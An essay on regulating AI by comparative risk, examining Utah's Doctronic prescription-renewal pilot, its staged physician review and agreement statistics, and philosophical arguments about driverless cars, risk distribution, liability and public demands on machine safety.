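Instead of banning an AI system or releasing it fully, a regulator can have people check its work, or release it in stages and review the results before each stage. Utah is trying both with Doctronic, a chatbot that renews prescriptions, in a pilot that opened in January 2026. A renewal costs the patient $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), and the chatbot can renew about 190 medicines, including drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and asthma.

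The state and the company signed their contract in October 2025. Under Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a renewal goes as follows:

1. The patient proves her identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. Doctronic looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national prescription database.
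3. It asks whether the drug is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health.
4. If her answers fit its guidelines, it renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. If not, it passes the case to a physician.

Doctronic can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. The patient or her pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point.

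### Three stages

The agreement reduces supervision as the number of patients grows:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before any renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Nonalgorithmic and JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* both report a stricter rule, in which physicians check the first 250 renewals in each group of medicines. The signed agreement instead sets a single total of 250 patients across all medicines, which is little more than one patient per medicine. Most patients take the common ones, so some of the rarer drugs could reach stage 2 before a physician has reviewed any of their renewals. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program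 in Utah* reports a looser plan for stage 2, in which the company would check only 10% of cases.

Staged release is supposed to make each step depend on the results of the one before. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) says that Doctronic has to demonstrate "consistent safety" before it leaves stage 1. But the agreement only lists what to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, and sets no score that Doctronic has to reach.

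Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs, does set pass marks. According to a summary from the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI must agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The first mark allows at most four disagreements. A system that physicians would disagree with 1% of the time has about an 89% chance of passing, and one they would disagree with 4% of the time has about a 3% chance. So 250 cases are enough to tell a good system from a mediocre one if the standard for a good system is set in advance.

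### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to look at those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the physician wanted more information, such as a lab result. A second physician then looked at the case. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out roughly like this:

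| The AI's decision | The physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | The first physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | The first wanted more information, but the second agreed with the AI | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Pass to a physician | The AI was right to pass it on | 193 |
| Pass to a physician | The AI was too cautious | 87 |

Doctronic's 97% agreement figure adds the first two rows, so it counts a renewal as right if either physician approved it. According to Fierce Healthcare, the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The 91% figure is a better guide to how often one physician agrees with the AI. Neither figure would meet Legion's first pass mark, though the two pilots may not count agreement in the same way.

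High agreement is also easy to reach when most requests are fine. These physicians apparently thought about 742 of every 1,000 requests were fit for renewal (655 + 87), so a program that approved everything would have agreed with them 74% of the time. Doctronic agreed with them about 85% of the time. The difference is larger for the 258 prescriptions that a physician wanted to hold back. The program that approved everything would have renewed all of them, while Doctronic recommended only 65, so it seems to screen out most of the doubtful cases.

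Later figures are less favorable. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained data that Doctronic had reported to the state, and the radio station KUER published them in October. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, people made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter, far below 72%. Presumably many requests ended before the AI could recommend anything, for instance because the patient gave up or the drug wasn't on the list. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern.

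The reviewers in the five-month results were Doctronic's own physicians. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) objected that nobody had planned an independent evaluation. The state has since asked ten volunteer clinicians to review the data. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state also brought in outside evaluators in October, when it added pilots in acne care and postpartum physical therapy.

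### Agreement and correctness

A physician and an AI can agree and both be wrong. The reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient's kidneys are failing and she doesn't know it, the AI won't find out by asking her, and neither will the physician who reads the conversation. Suppose 20 of 1,000 renewals are dangerous for reasons that only a blood test would show. The reviewers could agree with all 1,000, and those 20 patients would still be in danger.

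A reviewer's disagreement with the AI doesn't prove that the AI was wrong. Physicians' prescribing varies a good deal between doctors and for the same doctor on different days, as *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription* points out. In Utah, second reviewers sided with the AI on about two-thirds of the renewals that first reviewers had questioned. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, wrote to the state's medical board that agreement rates alone do not establish safety. It wants evaluators to look directly for medication errors and missed problems.

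Doctronic also reports no adverse events. The agreement requires it to tell the state about bad outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware", but many patients who have a bad reaction will go to an emergency room without telling the chatbot. Flynn's study of American hospitals showed that voluntary reports can miss nearly all errors. Calling every patient after a month, or checking hospital records, would produce a more convincing figure.

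### What 250 patients can show

Even with perfect detection, the first two stages would probably miss rare harms. If none of the 250 patients in the first stage were seriously injured, the 3/n rule would give 95% confidence only that the risk is below 1.2%, or about one in 83. The limit would fall to about one in 417 if there were still no serious injuries after all 1,250 patients in the first two stages. If the true risk were one in 10,000, the chance of seeing even one injured patient would be 2.5% in the first stage and about 12% across both.

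In stage 3 the physicians review only a sample of renewals. If they check 5% at random, they will miss about 19 out of 20 dangerous ones, and when they do find one, the patient may already have been taking the drug for weeks. Sampling can still reveal that a fault has become common, but to protect people from rare and severe reactions, the state has to rely on other measures, above all limits on which drugs the AI may renew.

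### The dispute over health records

Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not her blood tests, her blood pressure or her doctor's notes from the last visit. Critics wanted Utah to require access to her full health record, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered this in its *Policy Memorandum* of May 6, 2026.

The Office accepted that a full record would help. Its main argument was that ordinary renewals often happen without one:

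- Emergency doctors prescribe for patients they have never met.
- In many practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of renewal requests and gives each one only a brief look.
- Telehealth companies renew drugs without seeing earlier records.
- A Utah pharmacist can give a 30-day emergency refill, or repeat the last quantity, without the prescriber's approval.

Requiring full records would therefore hold the AI to a standard that several existing services don't meet.

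The Office was fairly candid about the weak points of this comparative standard. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her. Old records also matter most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's patients have. The Office conceded that precise national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are limited, so nobody has measured the baseline. Utah could measure it at little cost by giving the same 250 cases to clinicians who renew prescriptions from a queue and counting how many dangerous renewals they approve.

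The memorandum set out three options. Option A would have required either the patient's record or a free telehealth appointment before the AI could renew a prescription. Option B would have Doctronic recommend these steps and note the reason if the patient declined. Option C would have changed nothing. The Office chose B, partly because 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and might lose access under A. But those adults could still have taken the free appointment, so option A would have excluded far fewer than 22%.

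The Office also argued that records would add little safety because the list of medicines already left out the drugs for which records matter most. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memorandum. Its opening pages mention metformin and statins, which are both on the list, as drugs for which lab results are relevant. Its closing pages propose that patients taking any of three blood thinners have current lab results on file. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," Jaiswal and colleagues wrote in JAMA Internal Medicine, in a passage Nonalgorithmic quotes.

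### The physicians' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the missing records and also wrote that every refill calls for a fresh clinical decision, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Stanford Law School's summary adds that doctors use expiring prescriptions to get patients in for a checkup, where they may find other problems.

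That practice also harms people, because some patients run out of medicine instead of making the appointment. The memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year after not taking their drugs as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription, including not being able to afford it. Nobody knows how many of those deaths easier renewal would prevent. About three months into the pilot, the state acknowledged in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had no robust evidence of benefits.

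The board asked the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused the next day, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. But two weeks later, the memorandum proposed several changes that critics on the state's medical and pharmacy boards had requested. Doctronic would stop renewing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. It would ask patients on blood thinners about bleeding before each refill and require them to see a physician after about 90 days. It would never renew a short course of steroids by itself.

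The ability to change in this way makes a pilot better. But doctors and pharmacists knew about these dangers long before January, and the board learned of the program only after it had started. The state could have gotten the same advice without exposing any patients. A trial is worth its risks when it addresses questions that nobody can answer beforehand, such as how often real patients give the chatbot misleading answers.

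### Reviewers who trust the machine

Gershenson's call for human oversight assumes that the human will notice the machine's mistakes. The American College of Physicians is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, a 2026 editorial, still holds that current evidence may justify supervised use in some settings but not autonomous prescribing. Its case for supervised use depends on supervisors catching the system's errors.

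Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI, including how to check its output. Each worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those physicians scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those given sound advice. Their training had not been enough to protect them, even though they were free to ignore the advice. Doctors might be more careful in a clinic, where errors can harm patients, but clinicians in the 2024 Kenyan study followed more than half of their tool's harmful recommendations.

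Rare errors make the job harder, because a reviewer who has approved 400 good renewals in a row will probably read the next one less closely. Airports deal with this by projecting fake weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether staff notice. Utah could add invented patients with dangerous drug combinations to the reviewers' queue to measure what share the reviewers catch. It needs that figure to know how much protection the first stage gives.

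### When review makes things worse

Reviewers can also block good decisions. Let e be the share of the AI's renewals that are unsafe, c the share of unsafe renewals that the reviewer catches, and f the share of safe renewals that the reviewer wrongly holds up. If an unsafe renewal does k times as much harm as a needless delay, review does more good than harm when

k × e × c > (1 − e) × f

Suppose reviewers catch half of an AI's unsafe prescription renewals and delay 6% of the safe ones. If 2% of renewals are unsafe, review is worthwhile as long as an unsafe renewal is at least about six times as bad as a delay, which it surely is for most drugs. If the AI improves until only 0.1% are unsafe, an unsafe renewal has to be about 120 times as bad. Even if the reviewers are just as accurate as before, review could then do more harm than good for a hay fever spray but still be worthwhile for a blood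 thinner.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found a similar pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a review of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. Most of these experiments were not about medicine, so they can't settle whether a physician improves Doctronic's decisions, but they do show that adding a person is not automatically a safeguard.

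Review also takes time that clinicians could spend on patients. If checking a renewal takes three minutes, a million renewals a year would occupy about 28 full-time physicians, and checking a tenth of them would occupy about three. In some settings, requiring a reviewer would remove the whole benefit. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes the first AI that the FDA authorized to diagnose without a clinician's interpretation. The AI screens people with diabetes for eye damage, and in a trial with 900 patients it found 87% of cases, missing about one in eight. But many people with diabetes never get to an eye doctor, and in a randomized trial among young patients, on-the-spot screening by autonomous AI raised the completion rate to 100%.

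Supervision works better when it focuses on the riskiest cases. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 on a Swedish breast screening trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women. Two radiologists normally read every scan, but in the AI group, only scans that the AI rated as high-risk got two readers, and the rest got one. Radiologists in that group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Doctronic's third stage could similarly review every renewal of a blood thinner and very few renewals of vitamin D, instead of sampling all renewals at the same rate.

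### What a trial is worth

The memorandum's last argument for option B was that the data would probably be worth more than the remaining risk. An invented example shows when such an argument holds. Suppose a renewal system would prevent 100 serious injuries a year if it is better than the alternatives and cause 300 extra if it is worse. The state can release it now, refuse it, or try it on 1% of patients for a year and then decide. The trial gives the right answer 90% of the time. Over ten years, the expected numbers of injuries prevented are:

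| Policy | 30% chance that the system is worse | 1% chance that it is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | −200 | 960 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Try it for a year, then decide | 486 | 800 |

If there is a 30% chance that the system is worse, the trial is by far the best policy. It risks at most three extra injuries in its first year and usually stops a bad system from spreading. If the chance is 1%, the trial's harms outweigh its benefits, because it delays a system that is almost certainly good and has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it.

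The trial is valuable only if its result can change the decision at the end. If the state in the first column went ahead whatever the trial showed, the ten-year result would be about −180, hardly better than releasing the system at once. The missing pass marks therefore matter. By July Doctronic expected full automation soon, although nobody had said publicly what result would prevent it. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, raises a related problem that TechTarget calls "scope creep": once a system is in use, the company may change it substantially without facing the same scrutiny again. Results from the old version may then be a poor guide to the new one.

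The calculation also assumes that the trial confines the harm. A 30-day renewal of a cholesterol drug fits this assumption well, since a doctor can stop the drug if it causes trouble. Blood thinners fit it less well, because nobody can reverse a stroke or a brain bleed. And the harm must be detectable while the trial is still small, which is true of a wrong dose on a label but not of kidney damage that takes years to appear.

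Doctronic's patients must acknowledge that they are dealing with an AI before using it, and the people at risk are mostly the ones who agreed. That makes a trial of Doctronic easier to justify than a trial of driverless cars, which endangers pedestrians who never consented. Consent is weaker, however, if the patient has no doctor and her only alternative is to go without her pills.

Finally, someone has to be able to stop the trial. The agreement expires after 12 months unless Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy extends it, which it can do only once. The Office can also end the agreement at any time for any reason. But in KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026), Alan Smith, who chairs the medical board, said he was afraid that "nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths". The Office could address that fear by announcing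 a stopping rule, for example that it will suspend renewals of any drug as soon as two outside physicians independently judge three renewals of that drug dangerous.

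## Why a lower error rate may not be enough

Some critics object to using an AI system even when good evidence shows that it does less harm than the people it would replace. They may care about who gets hurt, who exposed those people to the risk, what sort of mistake the machine made or who will answer for it. Some of these objections are about harm that an error rate leaves out, which a better comparison can include. Others would remain even if the comparison were complete.

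### New victims

Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city, and a fleet of driverless cars would kill only 20. If human drivers would also have killed five of those 20, the fleet would save 95 people and kill 15 who would otherwise have lived.

Patrick Lin (2013), in *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier*, was troubled by the prospect of saving some people while killing others. In his most extreme case, driverless cars save all 32,000 people who then died on American roads each year but kill 31,000 others. He doubted that people would be quick to accept this, even though 1,000 fewer people would die. He also thought it would be arbitrary to require the cars to save two or three people for each one they kill, because no principle determines the right ratio.

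Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, agree that a liberal state may not sacrifice one person's right to life for the benefit of others, however large the benefit, but they deny that driverless cars do this. If a million residents all face the same risk, the fleet cuts each person's chance of dying on the road from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 50,000. When the city makes its decision, the fleet is in everyone's interest, including that of the 15 people it will kill. Likewise, advice to take a plane instead of a more dangerous boat is good even if the plane crashes.

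A rule against creating new victims would also prevent a city from lowering its speed limits, since any change to traffic changes who dies in crashes. If the city already had the fleet, the rule would count against going back to human drivers, because 95 people would die who would otherwise have lived.

Lin himself defends the cars on similar grounds. He argues that most people who would die under the present system are victims of bad luck, and that nobody has a right to have that bad luck fall on someone else.

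### Risks that nobody has looked for

This reply judges a policy by what each person could expect beforehand. The philosopher Johann Frick defends that approach with an imaginary virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) describes the choice between two vaccines. One saves every child but paralyzes one of each child's legs. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 children will die. If a healthy life is worth 10, a life with a paralyzed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine has an expected value of 8 for each child and the second 9.99. Frick concludes that the second is justifiable to every child.

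Rüger offers a counterexample to this reasoning. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will either shoot the one in the weakest box, who will die, or shoot at the other 25, whose injuries will reduce their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that a hostage named Zeta is in the weakest box, Rüger thinks you should save her, because nobody else stands to lose nearly as much. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weakest one. Letting the villain kill that person gives everyone better prospects, an expected 9.62 rather than 9.52. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make it right to let her die.

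In the same way, a driverless car can seem to make everyone safer because its developer doesn't know whom it endangers. If its software often fails to recognize people in wheelchairs, but the developer has never tested it on them, the available evidence may suggest that everyone's risk has fallen even though wheelchair users are in more danger than before. A developer who relies on the claim that everyone's risk fell therefore has to look for groups whose risk rose.

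However, Rüger's example doesn't support the original objection, because it compares one death with 25 lesser injuries, while the city has to choose between 100 deaths and 20.

### When cyclists are worse off

The reply fails if the city knows that one group will be in more danger. Suppose the yearly deaths are as follows:

| | Human drivers | Driverless fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclists | 5 | 10 |
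| Everyone else | 95 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 20 |

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept that a result like this could be a major ethical problem. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, cite a European Commission report that goes further and recommends that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls. One of their examples is a fleet that halves road deaths but whose only victims are children getting on and off school buses.

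Cyclists also walk and ride in cars, where the fleet reduces their risk, so whether they are worse off overall depends on how many of them there are. If 20,000 of the million residents cycle, the fleet adds 25 deaths per 100,000 cyclists and prevents 8.5 per 100,000 in their other travel, so they are worse off. If 100,000 cycle, it adds only 5 per 100,000, and they are better off. The break-even point is about 59,000 cyclists, assuming that they share equally in the other benefits.

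Giving every group a veto would also lead to deaths. If the 20,000 cyclists blocked the fleet, five fewer cyclists would die each year, but deaths among everyone else would rise by 85. And with enough groups, deaths will rise in some group by chance. This could happen among people born in March, for example, but a rise among cyclists probably has a cause that engineers can find, such as software that misjudges a bicycle's speed.

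The city can usually do better than either option in the table. It could keep the fleet off streets with many cyclists until the developer fixes the fault, or make the developer pay for separate cycle lanes. If neither were possible, refusing the fleet would be hard to defend, because 80 more people would die each year. But it would be just as hard to defend telling cyclists that they had no complaint, and the city would owe them something in return.

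A car's design can also move risk from rich to poor. Berkey (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, imagines a driverless car that meets a bus on a cliff road. If the car stays in its lane, the bus has about a 90% chance of going over the edge with 31 people aboard. If the car steers into the cliff wall, its one occupant has about a 10% chance of dying. A survey he cites found that most American consumers would rather buy a car that puts its occupants first. Berkey expects wealthier people to get driverless cars first, so if companies satisfied this preference, the danger would fall mainly on those who could not afford one. Robotaxis weaken this worry, because people can ride in one without buying it, but it remains for people who take the bus.

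### Hansson on imposing risk

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) objects to the usual practice of adding up risks and benefits without regard to who gets which. In his example, a chemical factory has a gas leak. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which will give each of 10,000 neighbors a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman leads to 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10. Hansson argues that a rational manager could still refuse to send him, to avoid treating one person so unfairly.

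An absolute right not to be exposed to risk would be no better. If your right not to be killed by me forbade everything I do that might kill you, I could never drive in your town. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, similarly argues that moral theories that don't allow harms to different people to be added up would rule out all action if they covered ordinary risky conduct.

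Hansson therefore starts with a right not to be exposed to risk and asks what can override it. He considers five possible answers:

1. **A greater benefit to anyone.** This would let a factory poison its neighbors if its customers gained enough.
2. **A greater benefit to the person exposed.** This would end most driving, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's trip.
3. **An exchange of the same risk.** I may endanger you by driving if you may endanger me by driving. But this doesn't cover people who exchange different risks, such as the neighbors of two factories who each use what the other factory makes.
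4. **A social system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage.** This allows such exchanges, but it would also allow a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and gets almost nothing for it.
5. **An equitable system that works to the person's advantage.** Hansson provisionally adopts this rule.

A zero-error standard fails for the same reason as an absolute right not to be exposed to risk. But reducing total errors isn't enough to satisfy Hansson's rule, because each person exposed to the risk can ask how she benefits from the system and whether her share of the risks and benefits is fair.

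Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, offers a way of applying such ideas. An analyst sorts the people involved into those exposed to the risk, those who benefit and those who decide, and then looks for troubling combinations of roles. Here is how four uses of AI might come out:

| Use of AI | Who bears the risk | Who benefits | Is the risk justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
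| A tool that catches clinicians' mistakes | Patients | The same patients | Yes, if it catches more than it causes |
| Robotaxis that hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers do | Passengers and pedestrians | Both groups, and the company | Probably |
| Tests on public roads of cars that are still worse than human drivers | Today's road users | Future road users and the company | Doubtful |
| A chatbot that replaces a hospital's nurse helpline and harms slightly more patients | Patients | The hospital and the seller | No |

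To see why the last one fails, suppose the chatbot saves the hospital $3 million a year and causes one extra serious injury, which an economist values at $1 million. The net benefit is $2 million, but patients suffer the injury and receive none of the savings. If the hospital spent the savings on more nurses in its emergency department, the same chatbot might pass.

Profit becomes a problem when the seller and the buyer accept a risk that falls on somebody else and keep the proceeds. Drug companies, by contrast, can profit from medicines that also help the people who take them.

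Hansson's rule doesn't specify what makes a system equitable or how much of society counts as one system. So a company could defend almost any risk by pointing out that the people harmed also enjoy cheap electricity and modern medicine. The rule works best for a specific comparison, such as whether the callers to one hospital's helpline are better or worse off.

Bhargava and Berkey (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, argue that under certain plausible conditions, choosing to drive yourself instead of riding in a driverless car would become like choosing to drive drunk. A pedestrian could then ask why she should accept extra danger so that someone else can enjoy driving.

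### One fault in every copy

Human mistakes are mostly independent of each other, while every copy of a program can fail at once. Take 100 hospitals that each have a 1% chance per day of giving a patient a dangerous overdose. With doctors, the errors happen separately. With a shared AI system, there is a 1% chance each day of a fault that causes an overdose in all 100 hospitals. The averages are identical:

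| | Doctors | Shared AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Average overdoses per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a day with none | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of a day with 10 or more | About 1 in 13 million | 1% |

If the region has enough antidote for 10 patients a day, it can treat nearly everyone the doctors overdose. When the AI system fails, 90 patients go untreated. The error rates are the same, but the AI system causes far more deaths.

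This is a good objection to comparing error rates, but a comparative standard can account for it. The regulator has to estimate the total harm from each event, including the harm caused when hospitals run out of antidote, instead of multiplying the number of errors by the usual harm per error.

An average is also less useful when a decision-maker can't count on good and bad luck evening out. Hansson compares a 0.1% chance of an accident that kills 50 people with a 10% chance of one that kills a single person. The first has the lower average, 0.05 deaths compared with 0.1. He thinks minimizing the average makes sense for road safety rules that cover thousands of accidents, but he sees no compelling reason to do it for a choice made only once. The difficulty is greatest for disasters so large that nothing could make up for them.

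Shared software can also be corrected everywhere at once. Koopman and Widen point out that putting the same computer driver in every car lets the whole fleet learn together, though it also creates a common cause of failure. An engineer who finds the overdose fault can correct it in 100 hospitals overnight, but no one can change how 1,000 doctors work that quickly. A regulator can keep much of this benefit and reduce the danger by requiring that updates go to a few hospitals first.

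### Strange mistakes and confident ones

AI systems sometimes fail at things that people find easy. In the 2023 Cruise accident, the car stopped after hitting the pedestrian, then drove off with her trapped underneath. Koopman's *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that any reasonable human driver would have remembered hitting her and stayed put. He expects the public to judge each crash by whether a human driver would have avoided it, and to give the cars almost no credit for crashes that never happened. He imagines driverless cars cutting American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 40, all in horrific accidents that no human driver would cause, and wonders whether people would accept them.

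Koopman is mainly predicting how people will react, which doesn't settle whether they would be right. In his example, the cars would save 39,960 lives a year. Human drivers also make mistakes that no computer would, such as driving home drunk.

Strange mistakes can still be worse than familiar ones because other people can't guard against them. A cyclist can be careful around a driver who is looking at his phone, but she can't tell when a self-driving car is about to misclassify her as a road sign. A bizarre failure may also indicate a wider fault, so regulators have reason to investigate it more thoroughly than an ordinary crash.

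False statements are harder to catch when they look like true ones. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, discusses lawyers who filed court documents citing cases that AI had invented. One database lists over 2,200 incidents of AI hallucination in legal cases. Williams argues that judging a legal tool requires knowing how often it fails, how badly, and how likely someone is to notice a failure before it does harm. He finds that existing studies of legal AI measure only how often the tools fail.

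If d is the chance that someone catches an error in time, its expected harm is no longer just probability times severity (p × s) but

p × s × (1 − d)

An AI tool can make fewer errors than a person and still do more harm if its errors are harder to catch. If a junior lawyer gets 2% of citations wrong and colleagues catch 90% of those errors, two bad citations per 1,000 go uncaught. If an AI tool gets 1% wrong, but so plausibly that colleagues catch only half, five go uncaught.

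Williams also distinguishes between mistakes in a document and things missing from it. A lawyer can look up a suspicious citation, but she has to redo the research herself to discover that the tool missed the most important case.

### Who answers for an error

Koopman and Widen object to using a good average safety record to excuse a particular death. In their example, a driverless car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian in a crosswalk while the car's owner sleeps, as the manufacturer had invited him to do. The law would treat a human driver who did this as negligent, even after 40 years without an accident. They write that someone who saves 1,000 lives doesn't get a "coupon for one free homicide". They want the computer driver held to the same standard, with the manufacturer responsible.

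They are right about what should happen after the crash, but this doesn't show that the car should have been kept off the road. A hospital may assign its best surgeon to an operation and still have to pay damages if she leaves a sponge in the patient. A city can approve the safer fleet and still hold its owner liable for every negligent death. The fleet's good average safety record is a reason to let the cars drive, but it doesn't give the owner a defense in court or an excuse for leaving a known fault unrepaired.

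Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin note that heavy liability could discourage companies from developing safer cars. Full protection from lawsuits, however, would weaken their incentive to make small improvements. In the city, a fair liability rule should favor the fleet. If the responsible party pays $5 million for each death, human drivers and their insurers pay up to $500 million a year and the fleet's owner pays at most $100 million. The fleet is at a disadvantage only if courts charge its owner much more per death than they charge drivers.

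Blaming the person using the machine is often unfair. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin cite German figures of about one injury accident for every 1.46 million kilometers driven. They doubt that someone with nothing to do could stay alert for the rare moment when an even safer self-driving car needed help. In their view, blaming a user for a death she had no real chance to prevent would be a kind of defamation. As one alternative, they discuss having all users share the cost of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance.

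Williams describes a similar problem in New York's courts. A model rule that judges may adopt requires anyone who files a document written with AI to review it carefully and make sure it contains no invented cases. The rule covers people who can't afford a lawyer and may have no help except the AI. They are the least able to check its output, and a judge may penalize them if they don't.

Some victims can't sue anyone because they can't show what harmed them. Hansson imagines a chemical that increases leukemia from 10 cases per 1,000 people to 15. Five of the 15 are ill because of the chemical, but no test can distinguish them from the other 10. A compensation fund could pay all 15 a third of their losses. An AI tool that made doctors miss slightly more cancers would leave its victims in the same position, but a fund for them would need statistics on how many cancers doctors missed before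 using the tool.

I suspect few pedestrians would accept five times the risk of being killed so that their families would have a human driver to blame. A regulator cannot use that suspicion as an argument, but people rarely have to choose between lower risk and having someone to hold responsible, because legislators can decide who will answer for an AI system's errors before anyone deploys it.

### Killing and letting die

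Many people believe that killing is worse than letting someone die. If they are right, the 15 deaths that the fleet causes might count for more than the 95 it prevents, because the city would be helping to cause deaths by approving the fleet but only allowing them by refusing it.

Steel's point that a ban is also an action is a partial answer. The city already licenses human drivers, so it is acting whether or not it bans automated ones. It has to choose which drivers to license, and both human and automated drivers will kill people.

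Another answer is that it matters how the victims die. In 1975 the philosopher John Harris imagined a "survival lottery", which picks healthy people at random and kills them for their organs, with each death saving at least two patients. Most people find the idea monstrous even though it lowers everyone's chance of dying early, so reducing everyone's risk isn't always enough to justify a policy. But the lottery saves patients only by killing the people it picks. The driverless fleet's 15 new victims would die in accidents that its engineers are trying to prevent, and the fleet would save just as many other people if those 15 survived.

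The distinction matters more for companies than for regulators. A company that decides not to build a medical chatbot has injured nobody, even if the chatbot would have saved lives, and most people would say it was free to stay out of medicine. But that freedom doesn't give the government a reason to stop somebody else from building one.

### Experiments on what people demand of machines

People often want machines to be safer than the humans they replace. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) describes three studies of this preference among Americans. In the first, which analyzed 1,745 responses, only 11% said they would ride in a driverless car that was 10% safer than the average driver. The typical respondent also believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove the way they did. Those who thought most highly of their own driving wanted the highest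 level of safety from driverless cars.

In the second study, respondents gave rankings instead, and the typical respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers. Respondents again generally set a higher standard for a driverless car than for a human taxi driver.

The third study, with 1,925 people, tested whether people would accept less safe driverless cars if they rated their own driving less highly. The researchers told half of the participants that most people overrate their own abilities. Those participants ranked themselves above 61% of drivers on average, compared with 73% for the other half, and they accepted less safe human taxi drivers. But the level of safety they wanted from driverless cars hardly changed. On average, participants in this study wanted a driverless car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

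Shariff and colleagues call such demands extreme, but requiring a car to be safer than 79% of drivers is much less strict than requiring it never to crash. It may be close to the UK legal standard of a careful and competent driver. The participants were also asked about hypothetical cars, and people may change their minds after riding in a robotaxi.

Some of the resistance comes from seeing a machine fail. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster to predict outcomes such as how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it beat the human. The same researchers later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

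The aversion isn't universal. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019 that people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Most of their participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, which may explain much of the difference.

People also react badly when a safety device hurts them. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff in which participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing to one with a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Among 10,000 people, the second vaccine would leave 100 fewer unprotected and harm one.

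### Bias or good reasons

Demanding more of a machine because you wrongly think you drive better than almost everyone else is a bias. So is abandoning a forecasting model over one bad forecast while forgiving a person who makes more of them. Lundgren, Hansson and Belin (2021) warn in *Self-Driving Vehicles* that a low tolerance for accidents could delay systems that would substantially reduce risk.

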